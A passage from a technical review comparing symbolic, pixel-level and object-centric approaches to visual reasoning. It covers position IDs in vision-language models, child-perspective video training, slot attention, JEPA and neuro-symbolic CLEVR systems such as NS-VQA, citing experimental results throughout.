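When the model then had to name the colour of the shape at A, it gave the colour of the object at B. The swap succeeded 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair, in the layers that fetch features, and far less often in earlier layers. Because D is an average over images with different contents, it can't contain the colour or shape of any particular object. Assouel and colleagues call D a position ID. It works like the object number in the first column of a scene table, which stays the same whatever the rest of the row contains.

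The published version of *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR. A blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, summarizes its account in three stages: the model retrieves the position IDs of objects mentioned in the text, selects the ID needed next, and uses that ID to retrieve features. The blogger reproduced most of the results but had trouble with some.

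### Where the index comes from

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) repeated the copying experiments on five models from three families to find out where the positions come from. A vision-language model has two main parts, a vision encoder that processes the image and a language model that produces the answer. Cui and colleagues found that both parts compute the order of the objects, but the encoder supplies most of the order information the model uses.

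A simple classifier, trained on the encoder's output vectors for 90 images, identified an object's place in the row of objects almost perfectly in 30 new images. It also worked on empty background, where its answers formed stripes lined up with the objects. So the information about where things are is spread over the whole picture, whereas a scene table keeps it in each object's table row.

Based on this finding, Cui and colleagues strengthened the position signal across all patches of ordinary photographs and retested the models on spatial relations they had previously got wrong. This corrected up to 55% of the errors. In those cases, the right information about the layout was already in the model but had too little influence on its answers.

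Calling these mechanisms emergent is a slight overstatement. A transformer has no built-in way to represent order, so its designers give each patch a code for its location or build location into the way patches are compared. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives an informal proof that any vision-language model with such a code will develop spatial IDs, under two assumptions it calls weak. Designers therefore supply the spatial information, and training turns it into an index for objects, but this is still much less than designers build into a domain-specific language.

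### Something like a program

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced a longer chain of steps in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model from the same family. Their images are strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and a typical question asks for the letter inside the star. Sixteen of the language model's 1,152 attention heads match the word "star" against the image and produce a pointer to the right panel. When the team copied in the output of those heads from a run where the answer was in a different panel, the model gave the letter from that panel 85.9% of the time. Copying the output of 16 random heads from the same layers had this effect at most 0.1% of the time. The same 16 heads also pointed to the right panel when the question named a colour.

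Gandikota and colleagues could transfer the target shape separately from the layout. Copying the queries of eight heads transferred the target, so that the model answered as if the question had named a different shape. This worked in 81% of cases. Copying the keys of eight heads transferred the locations of the shapes, and worked in 83%. Other heads then carry the pointer to the place where the answer will appear, and a last group uses it to retrieve the letter from the image.

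If several panels contain stars, the model has to list their letters without repeating any. It does this with a cursor, a record of how far along the strip it is, which it stores at the comma after each letter. When the team copied this record into a run that hadn't yet written anything, the model skipped a panel in 91% of pairs, as though it had already covered that panel.

This resembles the filter, look-up and loop of an ordinary program, though nobody programmed these steps. It also bears on Marcus's point about variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a related process in text-only models, which turn words into abstract variables, work on the variables, and turn the result back into words. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports that similar stages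 can also develop within the visual part of a system, in this case a vision transformer that receives the question along with the image.

### Where binding fails

The learned index is less dependable than a table. Assouel and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on grids of 9 and 16 objects. The objects had clearly different colours and shapes in the easy condition, while in the hard condition several objects shared a colour or a shape. For example, a hard grid of nine might contain every combination of three colours and three shapes.

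| Correct descriptions of the missing object | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Position IDs were weaker when objects shared features. For the last column, the team replaced the weak representation at one layer with the average representation for the same position in the easy condition, which recovered about half of the lost accuracy. They don't know why shared features weaken the IDs. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes other errors with crowded scenes, such as reporting objects that aren't there, and notes that people make similar mistakes.

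Qwen2-VL-7B was a small model even in 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. They still provide a useful contrast with a hybrid, whose executor counts sixteen rows as reliably as four, regardless of how many contain "red".

These studies show that a general-purpose network can acquire content-independent indices, which weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's case that someone must build them in. They don't show that a network can do this with little data. Alibaba trained Qwen2-VL on about 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text and image), starting from a language model already trained on trillions more. Nobody knows how much of that data the model needed to develop position IDs.

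### What one child sees

Children learn to recognize objects without anything like 400 million captioned pictures. If a network without built-in symbols could learn from what a child sees, its need for so much data would be due partly to the kind of data people usually train it on.

Several groups have tested this with SAYCam, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras that three young children wore for a couple of hours a week. Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained standard networks on 200 hours from one child, recorded over about two years. The networks learned from the frames alone, without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. To test the networks, the researchers trained classifiers on top of them using labelled images.

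Across the tests, the best networks averaged 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. They learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, but were less focused on objects than networks trained on ImageNet. Versions that generate images could complete a partly hidden object with a plausible outline and colour but rendered finer details poorly. Results for the other two children were very similar.

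Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added language in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of one child's video, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. The video yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to give matching vectors to frames and utterances that occurred together. In the test, it had to choose which of four frames matched a word such as "ball".

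The network was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A control network trained on utterances shuffled among the frames scored 26.7%, so the network's accuracy depended on training with correctly paired frames and utterances. CLIP scored 66.7%, after training on more than 10,000 times as many captions as the child's network had utterances. CLIP's lead was small partly because the test frames came from the same child's home as the network's training data. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the child's network was right only 34.7% of the time.

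*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to all three children, using automatic transcripts of over 500 hours of recordings. Networks of several designs learned words from each child's recordings, so the earlier result wasn't limited to one child or one network. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model from scratch on similar material and tests it on ten tasks adapted from a set of measures for infants and toddlers. The model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on some of the tasks.

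The results are less encouraging for larger and more varied recordings. *The BabyView Dataset* (Long, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 493 hours of sharper video from more children. Networks improved with more of this video but still performed worse than those trained on curated photographs, especially in vision.

### Does the appetite for data come from lacking symbols?

Orhan has twice estimated how much video, similar to what people see, a network without symbols would need to match people at sorting ImageNet's photographs. The 2021 estimate was at least a million years. *Scaling may be all you need* (2023) put it at about 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, for a network with 2.5 billion adjustable numbers and sharp images. Both figures are extrapolations, and the second could be badly wrong too, because the largest network in the later study had 633 million adjustable numbers and was trained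 on about 5,000 hours of video. But the estimate fell this far without adding symbols, which shows that much of the apparent need for data came from using small networks and blurry images.

The type of experience also seems to matter. A child moves around objects and sees them from many sides, which photographs from the internet don't reproduce. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that networks trained on sequences of views and information about the observer's movement match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception, which earlier methods had failed to do for decades.

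The child studies are good evidence against the strong claim that networks without built-in symbols can't learn anything useful from a child's share of data. They don't show whether symbols would help, because nobody in these studies trained a hybrid on the same 200 hours, and it isn't obvious what such a hybrid's vocabulary would be. A two-year-old still recognizes things far better than any of these networks, and the networks' lack of symbols is one possible explanation. Others are that the child has had many times more hours of experience, can pick things up and drop them, and may have been born with some idea of what an object is.

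### Ten times the pictures for each step

The most serious objection to relying on scale is that the returns diminish quickly. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five large collections of captioned images. They then compared these counts with how well 34 models, including versions of CLIP, handled each concept. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

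```
accuracy ≈ a + b × log10(number of pretraining examples)
```

If b is 10 percentage points, a concept gains 10 points when its examples increase from 1,000 to 10,000, and it needs another 90,000 examples to gain the next 10. The pattern held when the team accounted for similarity between the pretraining and test images. Over two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the collections. The team also built a test from 290 rare concepts, named "Let It Wag!" after the long tail of the distribution, and models did much worse on it than on ImageNet.

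Adding symbols doesn't remove this problem, because a hybrid also has to recognize things. If its neural network has hardly ever seen a pangolin, its table won't include "pangolin". But the curve describes single concepts, and the argument for symbols is mainly about combinations of concepts.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images containing sets of objects that never appeared together in its pretraining data. They could accurately predict its performance from how often each object had appeared separately. CLIP had evidently learned the objects as separate parts and could combine them in new ways, so it needs many examples of a pangolin and of a bicycle but apparently none of the two together.

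Networks find it easier to combine two objects side by side than two properties of one object. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks on controlled images while varying the number of images, the number of values each property could take, and the share of combinations shown. Showing more combinations helped, while adding images of the same combinations helped little. The additional combinations pushed the network towards representing an image as a vector to which each property adds a separate part.

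A little arithmetic shows why such a representation is so valuable. If the vector for an object is the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its shape, then

```
v(red cube) = v(red sphere) + v(blue cube) − v(blue sphere)
```

and a network can handle a red cube without having seen one. CLEVR's eight colours and three shapes make 24 combinations, but 10 well-chosen ones would determine all the rest (8 + 3 − 1). Uselis and colleagues proved that a representation of this kind allows perfect generalization from few combinations. When they examined pretrained models, including CLIP, they found better than chance but imperfect results, which suggests that the models have this structure only in part.

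The same arithmetic applies to CLEVR's swapped palettes. The training images in condition A covered 16 of the 24 combinations, including all three on the right-hand side of the equation, so a network with an additive representation could have worked out the red cube from them. The data was sufficient in principle, but training didn't lead the models to use it, and their accuracy fell to 51%. The scene table's separate columns are probably the symbolic side's clearest remaining advantage here, though a designer could also try to keep colour and shape apart by showing the network more varied combinations.

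### Black silhouettes

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University's medical school published a study in the journal iScience comparing human vision with more than 200 neural networks. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some became solid black silhouettes, while others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. A further set filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the overall shape.

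None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever the object could be identified only by its silhouette. The networks covered many designs and training methods, so the weakness isn't confined to one architecture.

Convolutional networks have long been known to favor texture over shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested people and networks on pictures that combined, for example, the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always chose the cat, while a standard network chose by shape only about 22% of the time. Retraining the same network on images with scrambled textures raised this to about 81%. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the bias comes from the design of feedforward convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it. The retraining result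 is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this claim. But preferring shape to texture when the two conflict is a weaker ability than recognizing a whole from the arrangement of its parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures this stronger ability with pairs of images that rearrange the same local pieces into different objects.

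Other results are more favorable to the networks. In the study described in University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the AI tools recognized the silhouette of a bear and the outline of a banana. In one experiment in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and text, matched or exceeded human accuracy. Networks can evidently recognize some objects by shape, and how far they fall behind people depends on the pictures.

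A hybrid that gets its symbols from one of these networks will have the same weakness. Lower-level structure might help, such as the separation of outline from surface in RCN, the CAPTCHA reader.

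## The middle view of learned objects and predictions without symbols

Some researchers agree with advocates of symbols that a vision model should work with something more abstract than pixels, but don't think people should have to define the vocabulary by hand. They build a network whose structure pushes it towards useful abstractions, and it learns those abstractions from unlabelled images or video.

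This idea has two main versions. In object-centric learning, the network represents an image as a small set of vectors called object slots, ideally one per object. In joint-embedding prediction, the network learns to predict feature vectors for hidden parts of an image or video instead of their pixels, and it has no separate slot for each object.

A set of slots is a bit like a scene table without column headings. Each object has its own row, but the row contains a few hundred numbers instead of words like "cube" and "blue". A hand-written executor therefore can't filter the rows for cubes, and another network has to learn to read the slots.

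### How slots divide up an image

Most recent object-centric models use a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It starts with feature vectors x₁ to x_N, one for each location in the image, which an ordinary network has already computed. It also has K slots, s₁ to s_K, which begin as random vectors. One round of updating works like this:

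```
M_ij    = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D          how well location i matches slot j
attn_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)     softmax over the slots l
W_ij    = attn_ij / Σ_l attn_lj         rescaled over the locations l
u_j     = Σ_i W_ij v(x_i)               weighted mean for slot j
s_j     ← GRU(s_j, u_j)                 updated slot
```

Here k, q and v are learned linear maps that produce the keys, queries and values of ordinary attention, and D is the length of those vectors. The GRU, a small network, combines the old slot with the new mean. Another small network can then refine the result.

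The important step is the second line, where Slot Attention applies the softmax over the slots, so their shares of each location add up to one. One slot's share of a location can grow only if another's shrinks, which Locatello and colleagues describe as competition. Ordinary attention would apply the softmax over the locations, so every slot could collect its information from the same object.

Suppose an image has three locations, two on a red sphere and one on a blue cube, and there are two slots, A and B. By chance, A starts out slightly more like the sphere and B more like the cube:

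| Location | Match with A, B | Share for A, B | Weight in A's mean | Weight in B's mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sphere, left side | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Sphere, right side | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Cube | 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

After one round, 93% of A's mean comes from the sphere and 69% of B's comes from the cube. In the next round, A should therefore match the sphere better and B the cube, making the division sharper. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. They point out that the procedure resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Unlike in k-means, training adjusts how the network measures similarity and updates the centres.

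All the slots start as random draws from the same distribution, so no slot specializes in cubes or in the left side of the picture, and a user can add slots after training.

To get the network to put objects in the slots, Locatello and colleagues trained it to rebuild the image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then blends the pictures according to the masks. Training reduces the difference between the blend and the original image. A slot can hold only a limited amount of information, so rebuilding is easier if each slot covers a region with a simple description, such as one plain-coloured block.

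On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the method's masks scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of pixels agree and is 0 for chance. A network that produced its slots without the competition scored 60.4%. The method also worked on greyscale images, and with 11 slots instead of 7 it still separated objects well in scenes with up to ten. It needed no labels, but it did need tens of thousands of images of the same kind of simple scene.

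Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) tested several such models on five datasets in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. The representations were useful for predicting objects' properties, and usually remained so when one object had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape. They were less reliable when the whole image changed, for example through cropping.

### From coloured blocks to photographs

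Locatello and colleagues expected their method to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds, and Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*. On realistic synthetic scenes, the method did about as well as cutting the picture into regular blocks, and on photographs its regions had little to do with the objects. The 2022 team suspected that rebuilding pixels was the wrong task. A model can reduce the pixel error quickly by getting the colours roughly right, which is enough to find a plain red block but not a spotted dog on a patterned rug.

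Their system, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention and changes what the slots have to rebuild. It uses DINO, a network that learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels and whose features tend to be similar across the whole of an object. DINO stays fixed and computes a feature vector for each patch. If h is the set of these vectors, the slots have to reproduce h:

```
loss = ‖y − h‖²        y = Σ_k m_k ŷ_k
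```

Here ŷ_k is what the decoder produces from slot k, and m_k is that slot's mask. The masks add up to one at every patch.

DINOSAUR correctly located at least one object in 67% of images from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, compared with 59% for TokenCut, a strong earlier method that also used no labels. DINOSAUR seems to work because its slots rebuild DINO's features instead of pixels. With that target, an image encoder trained from scratch did about as well as DINO, whereas a system that used DINO as its encoder but rebuilt pixels divided the photographs into stripes.

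The number of slots remained a problem, because DINOSAUR split objects into parts when it had too many. It also sometimes put several objects of the same kind into one slot. Any count of its training data has to include the roughly one million ImageNet photographs used to train DINO, although that training didn't need labels.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts the pixels of a video has to model details such as the exact ripples on a pond, which are unpredictable and rarely matter. JEPA instead predicts a representation of the hidden part of the video. According to *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026), the hope is that the encoder will keep only the information that helps with prediction.

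A typical JEPA hides part of an image or video. A context encoder E turns the visible part x into vectors, a predictor P uses these to estimate the vectors for the hidden part, and a target encoder Ē computes the vectors to aim for from the complete input y. Training reduces the distance between the two:

```
loss = ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖
```

Training could collapse, with both encoders giving the same vector for every input. The loss would then be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. *MJEPA* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to make the target encoder a slowly moving average of the context encoder instead of training it directly. LeJEPA, a newer variant, drops this arrangement and requires the vectors to spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud, as *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) explains.

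The best-known example is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), which learned from internet video and then from 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. It could then plan movements for robot arms in unfamiliar places. The survey *World Models* (2026) puts the internet video at over a million hours. So V-JEPA 2 needed very little robot data, but only after training on more than 16,000 times as much general video.

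V-JEPA 2.1 added training targets that preserve more spatial detail. *DepState-JEPA* (2026) also describes Causal-JEPA, which combines the two versions of the middle view by hiding the vectors of whole objects and predicting them from their surroundings. If an object's behaviour depends on its neighbours, the model has to learn how they interact. The other JEPAs suggest that a network can learn useful abstractions without slots. They provide less evidence about learning from small datasets, because their main successes came from training on very large ones.

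### Seven slots against 256 patches

People often cite compositional generalization as a reason for using slots, but few had tested it in visually rich scenes. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They built three synthetic worlds and reserved 20% of the possible kinds of object for testing. In CLEVRTex, a textured variant of CLEVR, the 192 kinds combine eight shapes, eight materials and three sizes. Super-CLEVR contains vehicles, and MOVi-C contains scanned household objects on realistic backgrounds.

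Each world had an easy, a medium and a hard training set, with 40,000 images in each. The easy set used 80% of all kinds of object, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%. Super-CLEVR has so many kinds that it needed lower shares of 10%, 5% and 1% to make the test difficult. Each image showed three to six objects and came with about 42 questions, so each training set had roughly 1.7 million questions.

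The comparison used DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and a slot model in the style of DINOSAUR. DINOv2 turns an image into 256 patch vectors, and the slot model compresses those vectors into 7 slots. A second network, the reasoner, received the question with either the patch vectors or the slots and chose an answer. Kapl and colleagues trained a small reasoner with two layers and a large one with five. The table shows the accuracy of both reasoners on the reserved kinds of object.

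| Training set | Small reasoner, patches | Change with slots | Large reasoner, patches | Change with slots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | 85.4% | −2.9 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | 70.3% | +3.0 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | 55.4% | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9% | −0.3 | 68.1% | −3.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0% | +1.6 | 63.0% | −2.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7% | +1.2 | 51.7% | +0.4 |
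| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5% | +1.0 | 60.0% | −0.8 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6% | +1.1 | 56.0% | −0.4 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4% | +1.6 | 54.0% | 0.0 |

Kapl and colleagues' results best fit the claim that slots make information easier to use. They conclude more broadly that slots are better for harder generalization, but that is true only of the small reasoner. With the large one, slots and patches practically tie on the hard sets. On CLEVRTex medium and hard, the small reasoner with slots did as well as the large one with patches. Reading 256 patches also takes about four times as much computation as reading 7 slots. The pattern was much the same with SigLIP2, another pretrained encoder.

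Using only 7 slots slightly lowered the slot model's accuracy. With 11, the large reasoner scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% on the three CLEVRTex sets, each slightly higher than with patches. Compression alone doesn't explain the benefit of slots, because clustering the patches into 7 groups by k-means gave far worse results than either slots or the full set of patches.

Kapl and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 1,024 to 40,000. On MOVi-C easy, the small reasoner did better with slots than with patches at every size. The large reasoner did too, except at 40,000 images, where patches matched slots. This is some of the most direct evidence that object structure reduces the need for task examples. But with the smallest training sets, the models barely beat one given no image, so the advantage of slots there has little practical value.

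The variety of the images mattered more than their number. About 16,000 images from an easy set were usually enough to match or beat all 40,000 from the medium set. Uselis and colleagues had found the same with ordinary networks.

MOVi-C is a flawed test of new combinations. Its 36 shapes and three sizes make 108 combinations, so the hard set should contain about 22 of them. That is too few to include every shape, so some of the errors may come from shapes the models had never seen.

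### A perfect table and an imperfect reasoner

Kapl and colleagues also gave the reasoner the true properties of every object, so it did not have to recognize anything. On CLEVRTex hard, the large reasoner answered 99.6% of questions correctly for familiar kinds of object. For the reserved kinds, the large reasoner answered only 76.2% correctly and the small one 70.2%.

This is surprising at first, because the input contains the answer to a question such as "What material is the large cone?" The likely reason is that the reasoner is itself a learned network, and it trained on only about 38 of the 192 kinds. There are 64 ways to pair a shape with a material, so at least 26 pairs never appeared. If every large cone in training was made of rusty metal, a network could treat "large rusty cone" as a single thing and still answer every training question, without learning that size, shape and material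 vary independently.

As with CLEVR's swapped palettes, a network with an additive representation could learn from 17 well-chosen combinations (8 + 8 + 3 − 2) out of 192. An executor that looks up the material column wouldn't need even those.

The scores also show roughly where the errors come from. On CLEVRTex easy, the large reasoner scored 99.2% with the true properties and 82.5% with slots, so nearly all the loss came from the visual representation. On the hard set, it scored 76.2% and 55.5%, losing about 24 points even with perfect information and another 21 with slots. Better object vectors alone would therefore not be enough. The result is a good argument for built-in rules, but only for questions that someone has written rules to cover.

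### Which images had the slot model seen?

The slot models had an advantage that the number of training images doesn't reflect. DINOv2 was already pretrained and stayed fixed, but Kapl and colleagues pretrained a separate slot model on the images of each training set, without the questions. At their reported settings of 300,000 steps with 128 images each, this would amount to 960 passes through 40,000 images. These images contained only the permitted combinations, so the test objects were still new, but each slot model had adapted to the look of its world before the reasoner began training on the questions.

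Kapl and colleagues don't say whether they repeated this pretraining for each of the smaller subsets. If they used the full training set, the slot model in the 1,024-image experiment had already trained on 40,000 images, and the result shows that it needed fewer questions and answers, but not that it needed fewer images. Even the 1,024 images came with around 43,000 questions. A fairer test would also let the patch-based model adapt to the same unlabelled images. Both systems relied on DINOv2, which was pretrained on a far larger collection of photographs.

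### Have segmentation models made slots unnecessary?

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that other methods have largely achieved the field's original goal. A segmentation model can outline the objects in an image, and any good encoder can then describe each one separately.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared the masks on synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects. For each true object, they found the predicted mask that fit it best, then averaged the overlap across objects. The best slot model scored 29.9%. HQES, a segmentation model that had never trained on such scenes, scored 63.8%, and Segment Anything scored 69.7%.

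They then used the masks to classify objects on misleading backgrounds. Their method, OCCAM, greys out everything except one object, crops the image around it, and passes the result to CLIP. On Waterbirds, where many birds appear against the wrong kind of background, CLIP's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 96.0%.

The 96.0% figure relied on knowing the correct answer. OCCAM has to choose which mask contains the bird, and it chose the one that gave that answer the highest probability. Without the answer, it scored 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, which swaps photographs' backgrounds, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 95.2% with the answer but fell to 88.6% without it. Rubinstein and colleagues say the version that uses the answer is meant to measure the quality of the masks, not for practical use. Choosing the relevant object hasn't become much easier, even though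 finding objects has.

Rubinstein and colleagues call HQES sample-efficient because it was trained on only 151,000 images, but those images came with object outlines, while slot models learn from images alone. They argue that there is no good reason to insist on learning without labels, and that infants have motion and depth to help them. This is reasonable for anyone who wants a working system for everyday photographs, but less helpful for someone with a new kind of microscope image and no outlines, or for someone asking how much supervision object perception requires. They also noted a lack of evidence that object-centric methods learn from fewer examples, a gap that Kapl and colleagues have since partly filled.

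*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) comes closest to a defence of slots on photographs. The researchers connected slot models to pretrained language models and asked questions about images. With 7 slots, the systems came close to DINOv2 with 196 patches at identifying whether an object was present, and both scored up to 82%. The slot models were further behind on general questions, scoring 58% to 66% against DINOv2's 71%. Slots were supposed to help most with tests like SugarCrepe, where a model must choose between a photograph's true caption and a slightly altered one. On that test, the slot models scored 68% to 77% and DINOv2 scored 82%.

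Singh and colleagues agree with Rubinstein and colleagues that how well a model finds objects is a poor measure of its success. The slot model that produced the best object masks was among the weaker ones at answering general questions.

The newest results are worse for slots. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested four slot methods with several language models and found that patches did better in almost every comparison. The gap was widest when the model had to locate an object from a description. Larger language models improved results more with patches than with slots, and increasing the number of slots from 7 to 144 didn't close the gap.

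One of their experiments tests the grouping separately from the slot vectors. They kept the masks of a slot model but replaced each slot with the average of DINOv2's features inside its mask. With 7 masks, a simple classifier named the object correctly 61% of the time, up from 49%, and the language model answered more questions correctly. When they used averages throughout, better masks also led to better answers. Dividing an image into objects therefore seems useful, but in this model the learned slots discarded information that the averages kept.

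Slots also disrupted the position IDs that Assouel and colleagues had found in vision-language models. With patches, the language model's internal activity in layers 21 to 24 reflected the position of the object in question fairly clearly. The signal was only about half as strong with slots.

Models that use image patches also had problems, because objects that a question didn't mention interfered with their answers. When Dey and colleagues blacked out all of those objects, two ordinary vision-language models became one to three percentage points more accurate at judging whether an object was present. Most of the interference arose in the language model, after the image had been converted to vectors.

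These findings are compatible with those of Kapl and colleagues. In the synthetic worlds, seven vectors could hold most of the information needed to answer the questions, the slot model had trained on the same world, and the reasoner had to learn from scratch. Photographs contain much more detail, and a large language model can process hundreds of patches. Slots look most useful for a small system in a narrow setting, where an engineer might also consider specifying the vocabulary by hand.

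### Where the three views part

The symbolic, pixel-level and middle views disagree on four main points. The first is whether any saving in data remains after counting outlines, property labels, written programs and pretraining. The second is whether a system can learn its symbols from ordinary answers or experience, or needs somebody to supply them. The third is whether gains on synthetic scenes carry over to real images, where the vocabulary is open and seven slots or fifteen property values leave a lot out. The fourth is whether the bottleneck is the representation or the reasoning. A better encoder should help any system if the problem is the representation, but if it is the reasoning, a learned reasoner will make mistakes that an executor wouldn't, even with a perfect description of the scene.

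## How much data hybrid systems need on synthetic scenes

Since 2018, accuracy on CLEVR has been of little use for comparing the designs. People answer 92.6% of its questions correctly, and that year a pixel-level network reached 98.9% and a hybrid reached 99.8%. Researchers therefore began to compare how much data each design needed to reach such scores. Early results seemed to strongly favor hybrids. In one comparison using a tenth of the training images, a hybrid still scored 98.9%, while a leading pixel-level network fell to 67.3%.

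These systems are old, and few people would still train a question-answering model on CLEVR from scratch. But CLEVR is controlled enough that we can work out what information each system received and what reduced the amount of training data needed.

### NS-VQA and its 270 programs

Yi and colleagues named their hybrid NS-VQA (VQA stands for visual question answering). Its first part, the scene parser, fills in the table of objects. Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, outlines each object and identifies its shape, colour and material. The system drops any detection with a confidence below 0.9. A second network estimates each object's position from both the cut-out object and the whole picture, because the cut-out alone doesn't show how far away the object is.

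The question parser works like a 2010s machine translation program, translating questions into programs in CLEVR's domain-specific language. One network processes the question in both directions, and another generates the program one token at a time, giving more weight to the question words most relevant to each token. The executor then runs the program on the table. If two steps are incompatible, for example because one returns a number and the next takes an object, the executor picks one of the possible answers at random.

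The question parser trains in two stages. It first learns to reproduce a small set of written-out programs. It then trains with REINFORCE on questions that come only with answers. The parser generates a program, the executor runs it, and a correct answer makes the parser more likely to generate that program again. The second stage works only if the parser already generates correct programs occasionally, so the first stage has to train it to that point.

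How far it gets depends heavily on the number of programs. Yi and colleagues tried one, two and three programs from each of CLEVR's 90 question families:

| Written-out programs | Counting | Comparing two numbers | Naming a property | All questions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 64.5% | 53.7% | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| 180 | 85.0% | 83.4% | 92.2% | 89.5% |
| 270 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Comparing two numbers is a yes/no task, so 53.7% is barely better than guessing. The figures are averages of three runs, and the runs with 90 and 180 programs varied much more than those with 270. With 90 programs, the parser sees only one of the several phrasings in each question family, which may be why it did so badly. At 270 programs, the method is close to its minimum, even with all of CLEVR's training questions and the 4,000 labelled images.

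The programs made NS-VQA's reasoning more reliable. IEP, an earlier model, also writes a program for each question but runs it with neural modules that it has to learn. Trained on 9,000 written-out programs, IEP recovered the true program for only about half the questions, and it often produced a long, wrong program that happened to give the right answer. NS-VQA recovered 88% of programs when trained on 500.

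NS-VQA did less well when CLEVR's colour palettes for cubes and cylinders were swapped between training and testing. After training on condition A, where each of these shapes comes in only four colours, it scored 63.9% on condition B. FiLM and TbD, which have no symbolic layer, scored 78.8% and 75.4%. The network that filled in NS-VQA's table of objects had learned to use colour as a clue to shape. For ordinary CLEVR, the detector sorts objects into 48 classes such as "blue rubber cube", one for each combination of shape, colour and material. Condition A contains no examples of 16 of those classes.

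Yi and colleagues fixed the problem by training a separate shape network on greyscale pictures, which raised accuracy on condition B to 98.4% without any images from B or other new data. The fix relied on a person knowing that colour doesn't determine shape.

### How the Concept Learner gets its symbols from answers

The Concept Learner of Mao and colleagues, also called NS-CL, does without the property labels and the written-out programs. It still uses Mask R-CNN to find the objects, but nobody tells it which of them are red or round. A network turns each detected object into a vector o, and for each attribute, such as shape, a learned operator maps o into a space where the system compares it with a learned vector for each concept:

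```
Pr[object i is a cube] = σ( (⟨ShapeOf(o_i), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ )
```

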